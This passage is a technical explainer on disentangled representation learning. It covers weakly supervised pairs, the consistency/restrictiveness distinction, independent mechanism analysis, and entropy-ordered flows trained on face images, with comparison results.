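and the other terms don't change either. More complicated changes inside the block do cost something, at least if the pairs really follow the assumed Gaussian model. At ρ = 0.9, the squares of the coordinates correlate at only 0.81 between partners, and every other curved function also falls below 0.9. The pairs can therefore determine the digit block up to a rotation or reflection, which is enough for swapping the whole block or measuring distances in it.

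The residual factor has much more freedom because no pair shares it. For coloured digits, suppose two of its coordinates are slant and stroke thickness. A second map could rotate these two by an angle, in radians, equal to the first colour coordinate. The rotation changes neither the norm nor the volume, so the loss for every pair stays the same. Suppose a digit has colour coordinate 0, slant 1 and thickness 0, and its colour coordinate is then changed to 1.57, a quarter turn. The second map keeps the residual at (1, 0), but this now decodes to slant 0 and thickness −1, so recolouring the digit also straightens it and thins its stroke.

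In practice, trained maps probably avoid such strange solutions because networks learn simpler functions more easily. In the animal pictures from Esser and colleagues, for example, swapping the species didn't change the gaze direction. The loss doesn't enforce this, so the result is evidence of what the network tends to learn.

### Two halves of disentanglement

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, explain this gap by splitting disentanglement into two properties. A factor is consistent if its concept stays fixed whenever the factor does, whatever happens to the other factors. It is restrictive if changing it changes only its own concept. For a factor I, consistency means

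E ‖ e_I( g(u_I, u_rest) ) − e_I( g(u_I, u′_rest) ) ‖² = 0

where g turns factors into data, e_I measures the true concept, and u_rest and u′_rest are two independent draws of everything else.

Pairs that share a known concept guarantee consistency for it if the model reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly. A consistent factor is not necessarily restrictive, because restrictiveness requires all the other factors, taken together, to be consistent. For coloured digits, the two kinds of pair make the digit and colour factors consistent, so recolouring an image cannot change its digit. Guaranteeing that recolouring also preserves the handwriting requires pairs that share digit and handwriting but differ in colour.

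Such pairs are easy to make by giving one image two colours. Doing the same for the digit factor would require a 3 and a 7 with the same handwriting, and it's unclear what that would mean. The sketch pairs for roundness, by contrast, are supposed to share everything except roundness, which can make the roundness factor restrictive but does not make it consistent.

### When the pairs share too much

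One doesn't even have to know which concept a pair shares. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, consider pairs in which the second image keeps a random set S of factors from the first and draws the rest afresh. They prove that matching the distribution of these pairs recovers every factor, up to order and a separate rescaling of each, if:

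- the factors are independent and continuous and have the same distribution;
- the mixture is smooth and has a smooth inverse;
- the number of factors that change is fixed and known;
- the amount of data is unlimited.

The shared sets must also vary enough to isolate each factor. If S and S′ are the sets for two random pairs, then for every factor i

P( S ∩ S′ = {i} ) > 0

Factor i must have a nonzero probability of being the only factor on both lists. The coloured digits do not meet this condition for handwriting, because handwriting is never on a list.

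Photographs can violate it for named concepts too. If both images in every species pair come from the same zoo enclosure, S always contains species and background together. No intersection separates them, so the pairs determine at most one block that holds both. Adding pairs that share species and pose but not background would help, because species is then the only concept common to both kinds of pair. By the rules of Shu and colleagues, consistency for two overlapping sets implies consistency for their overlap.

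Correlated concepts violate the independence condition. Pairs matched on beard also match on gender more often than chance, so the pairing does not draw gender independently for each member. The definitions in Shu and colleagues allow for this because they draw the other factors conditional on the shared one. A model with correlated factors could therefore still benefit from such pairs. But the pair loss assumes independent Gaussian factors, so the true beard and gender factors, which are correlated, cannot fit it perfectly.

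Locatello and colleagues admit that their assumptions may not hold in practice, since digits, for example, are not continuous. The practical versions of their method use the model's own codes to estimate which factors have changed. These versions nevertheless reliably learned disentangled factors in a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm.

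### Restricting the map

The remaining option is to limit the map itself. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, propose that each factor should move the data in its own direction, at right angles to the directions of the others. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹, whose column J_i gives the change in the code when factor i changes slightly. Their contrast measures how far the columns are from being orthogonal:

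contrast = Σ_i log ‖J_i‖ − log |det J|

It is zero if all the columns are at right angles to each other and positive otherwise. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that reordering or separately rescaling the factors doesn't affect it.

Suppose the code is (3 · smile, beard). The columns are (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the contrast is log 3 − log 3 = 0. After the 45-degree rotation, both columns have length √5, and the contrast is log 5 − log 3, or about 0.51. A penalty on the contrast therefore favours the original factors. But if smile and beard moved the code equally far, the rotated columns would still be at right angles, so the contrast would be 0 for both sets of factors and the penalty could not distinguish them.

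Gresele and colleagues show that the principle rules out a large class of counterexamples, but they do not prove identifiability. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) confirms that orthogonality alone is not enough for identifiability in the most general case. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023), Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues extend the approach to data that lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, as latent codes often do.

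Latent codes pose a further difficulty because distances between hidden activations depend on arbitrary scales, whereas distances between images have a fixed meaning in pixels. If a coordinate of z is multiplied by ten and the weights in G applied to it are divided by ten, the model still computes the same function, but directions that were at right angles generally no longer are.

### Entropy-ordered flows

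Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, used this contrast to train flows on face photographs without any labels. Their entropy-ordered flows minimise

loss = ½‖T(x)‖² − log |det T′(x)| + λ · contrast

The flow works directly on 28 by 28 pixel images x (2,352 numbers each), with a little added noise. Computing every column of J would be slow, so each training step uses one random column per image and takes about 2.5 times as much computation as a step in an ordinary flow. After training, the average of log ‖J_i‖ measures how strongly coordinate i affects the image, and adding a constant to it gives the coordinate's entropy. Sorting the coordinates by entropy puts features such as head pose near the top and noise at the bottom.

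Galperin and Köthe aim for statistical identifiability, which means that repeated training finds the same features. This is a weaker property than recovering the true causes of the images, which they do not claim to do. They prove that a linear version finds the principal components, the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance. For nonlinear flows, they rely on experiments.

Runs with different random seeds were compared by measuring the angles between the directions in which matching coordinates move an image. A coordinate counts as stable if the squared cosine of this angle averages at least 0.5. With λ = 1, there were 121 stable coordinates after 300 passes through the data and 154 after 500. An ordinary flow had none, as the rotation argument predicts.

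The threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because a squared cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. A coordinate that mixes smile and beard equally in one run would still match the pure smile coordinate of another. Galperin and Köthe call the threshold conservative, since features below it still look similar in pictures. Random directions in so many dimensions would score close to zero, so chance doesn't explain the agreement, but the agreement doesn't establish that each coordinate keeps one precise meaning.

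Stable features do not necessarily match human concepts. The table compares stability with how well coordinates match labelled face attributes. The last two columns show a disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, for rendered images whose true factors are known.

| Model | Stable face features | Match with face attributes | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 121 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
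| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| FactorVAE | 16 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary flow | 0 | 0.00 | – | – |

The setting with the most stable features does not match the face attributes best. On dSprites, it also scores lower than the other setting and both autoencoders in the table, although two further autoencoders, β-VAE and AnnealedVAE, scored slightly lower still, at 0.06 and 0.04. For the faces, each autoencoder had only 32 coordinates, which limits how many stable features it could have.

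Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the features come from the data. Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of all the training images in the same way and retrained the network. After they reversed the shuffle, the features matched the originals, including small local ones such as eye gaze and glasses. The network had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it must have learned this from the faces.

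The result depends on the training settings and the data. In shorter training runs, replacing the flow's learned mixing matrices with fixed ones reduced the number of stable coordinates from 47 to 3. Raising λ to 10 also reduced stability, probably because the estimate from random columns became too noisy. Faces suit a Gaussian because they form a single connected group. Galperin and Köthe expect difficulties with separate clusters, such as digit classes, because the penalty works against the sharp stretching that a flow needs between clusters. The codes just before a classifier's last layer often form such clusters.
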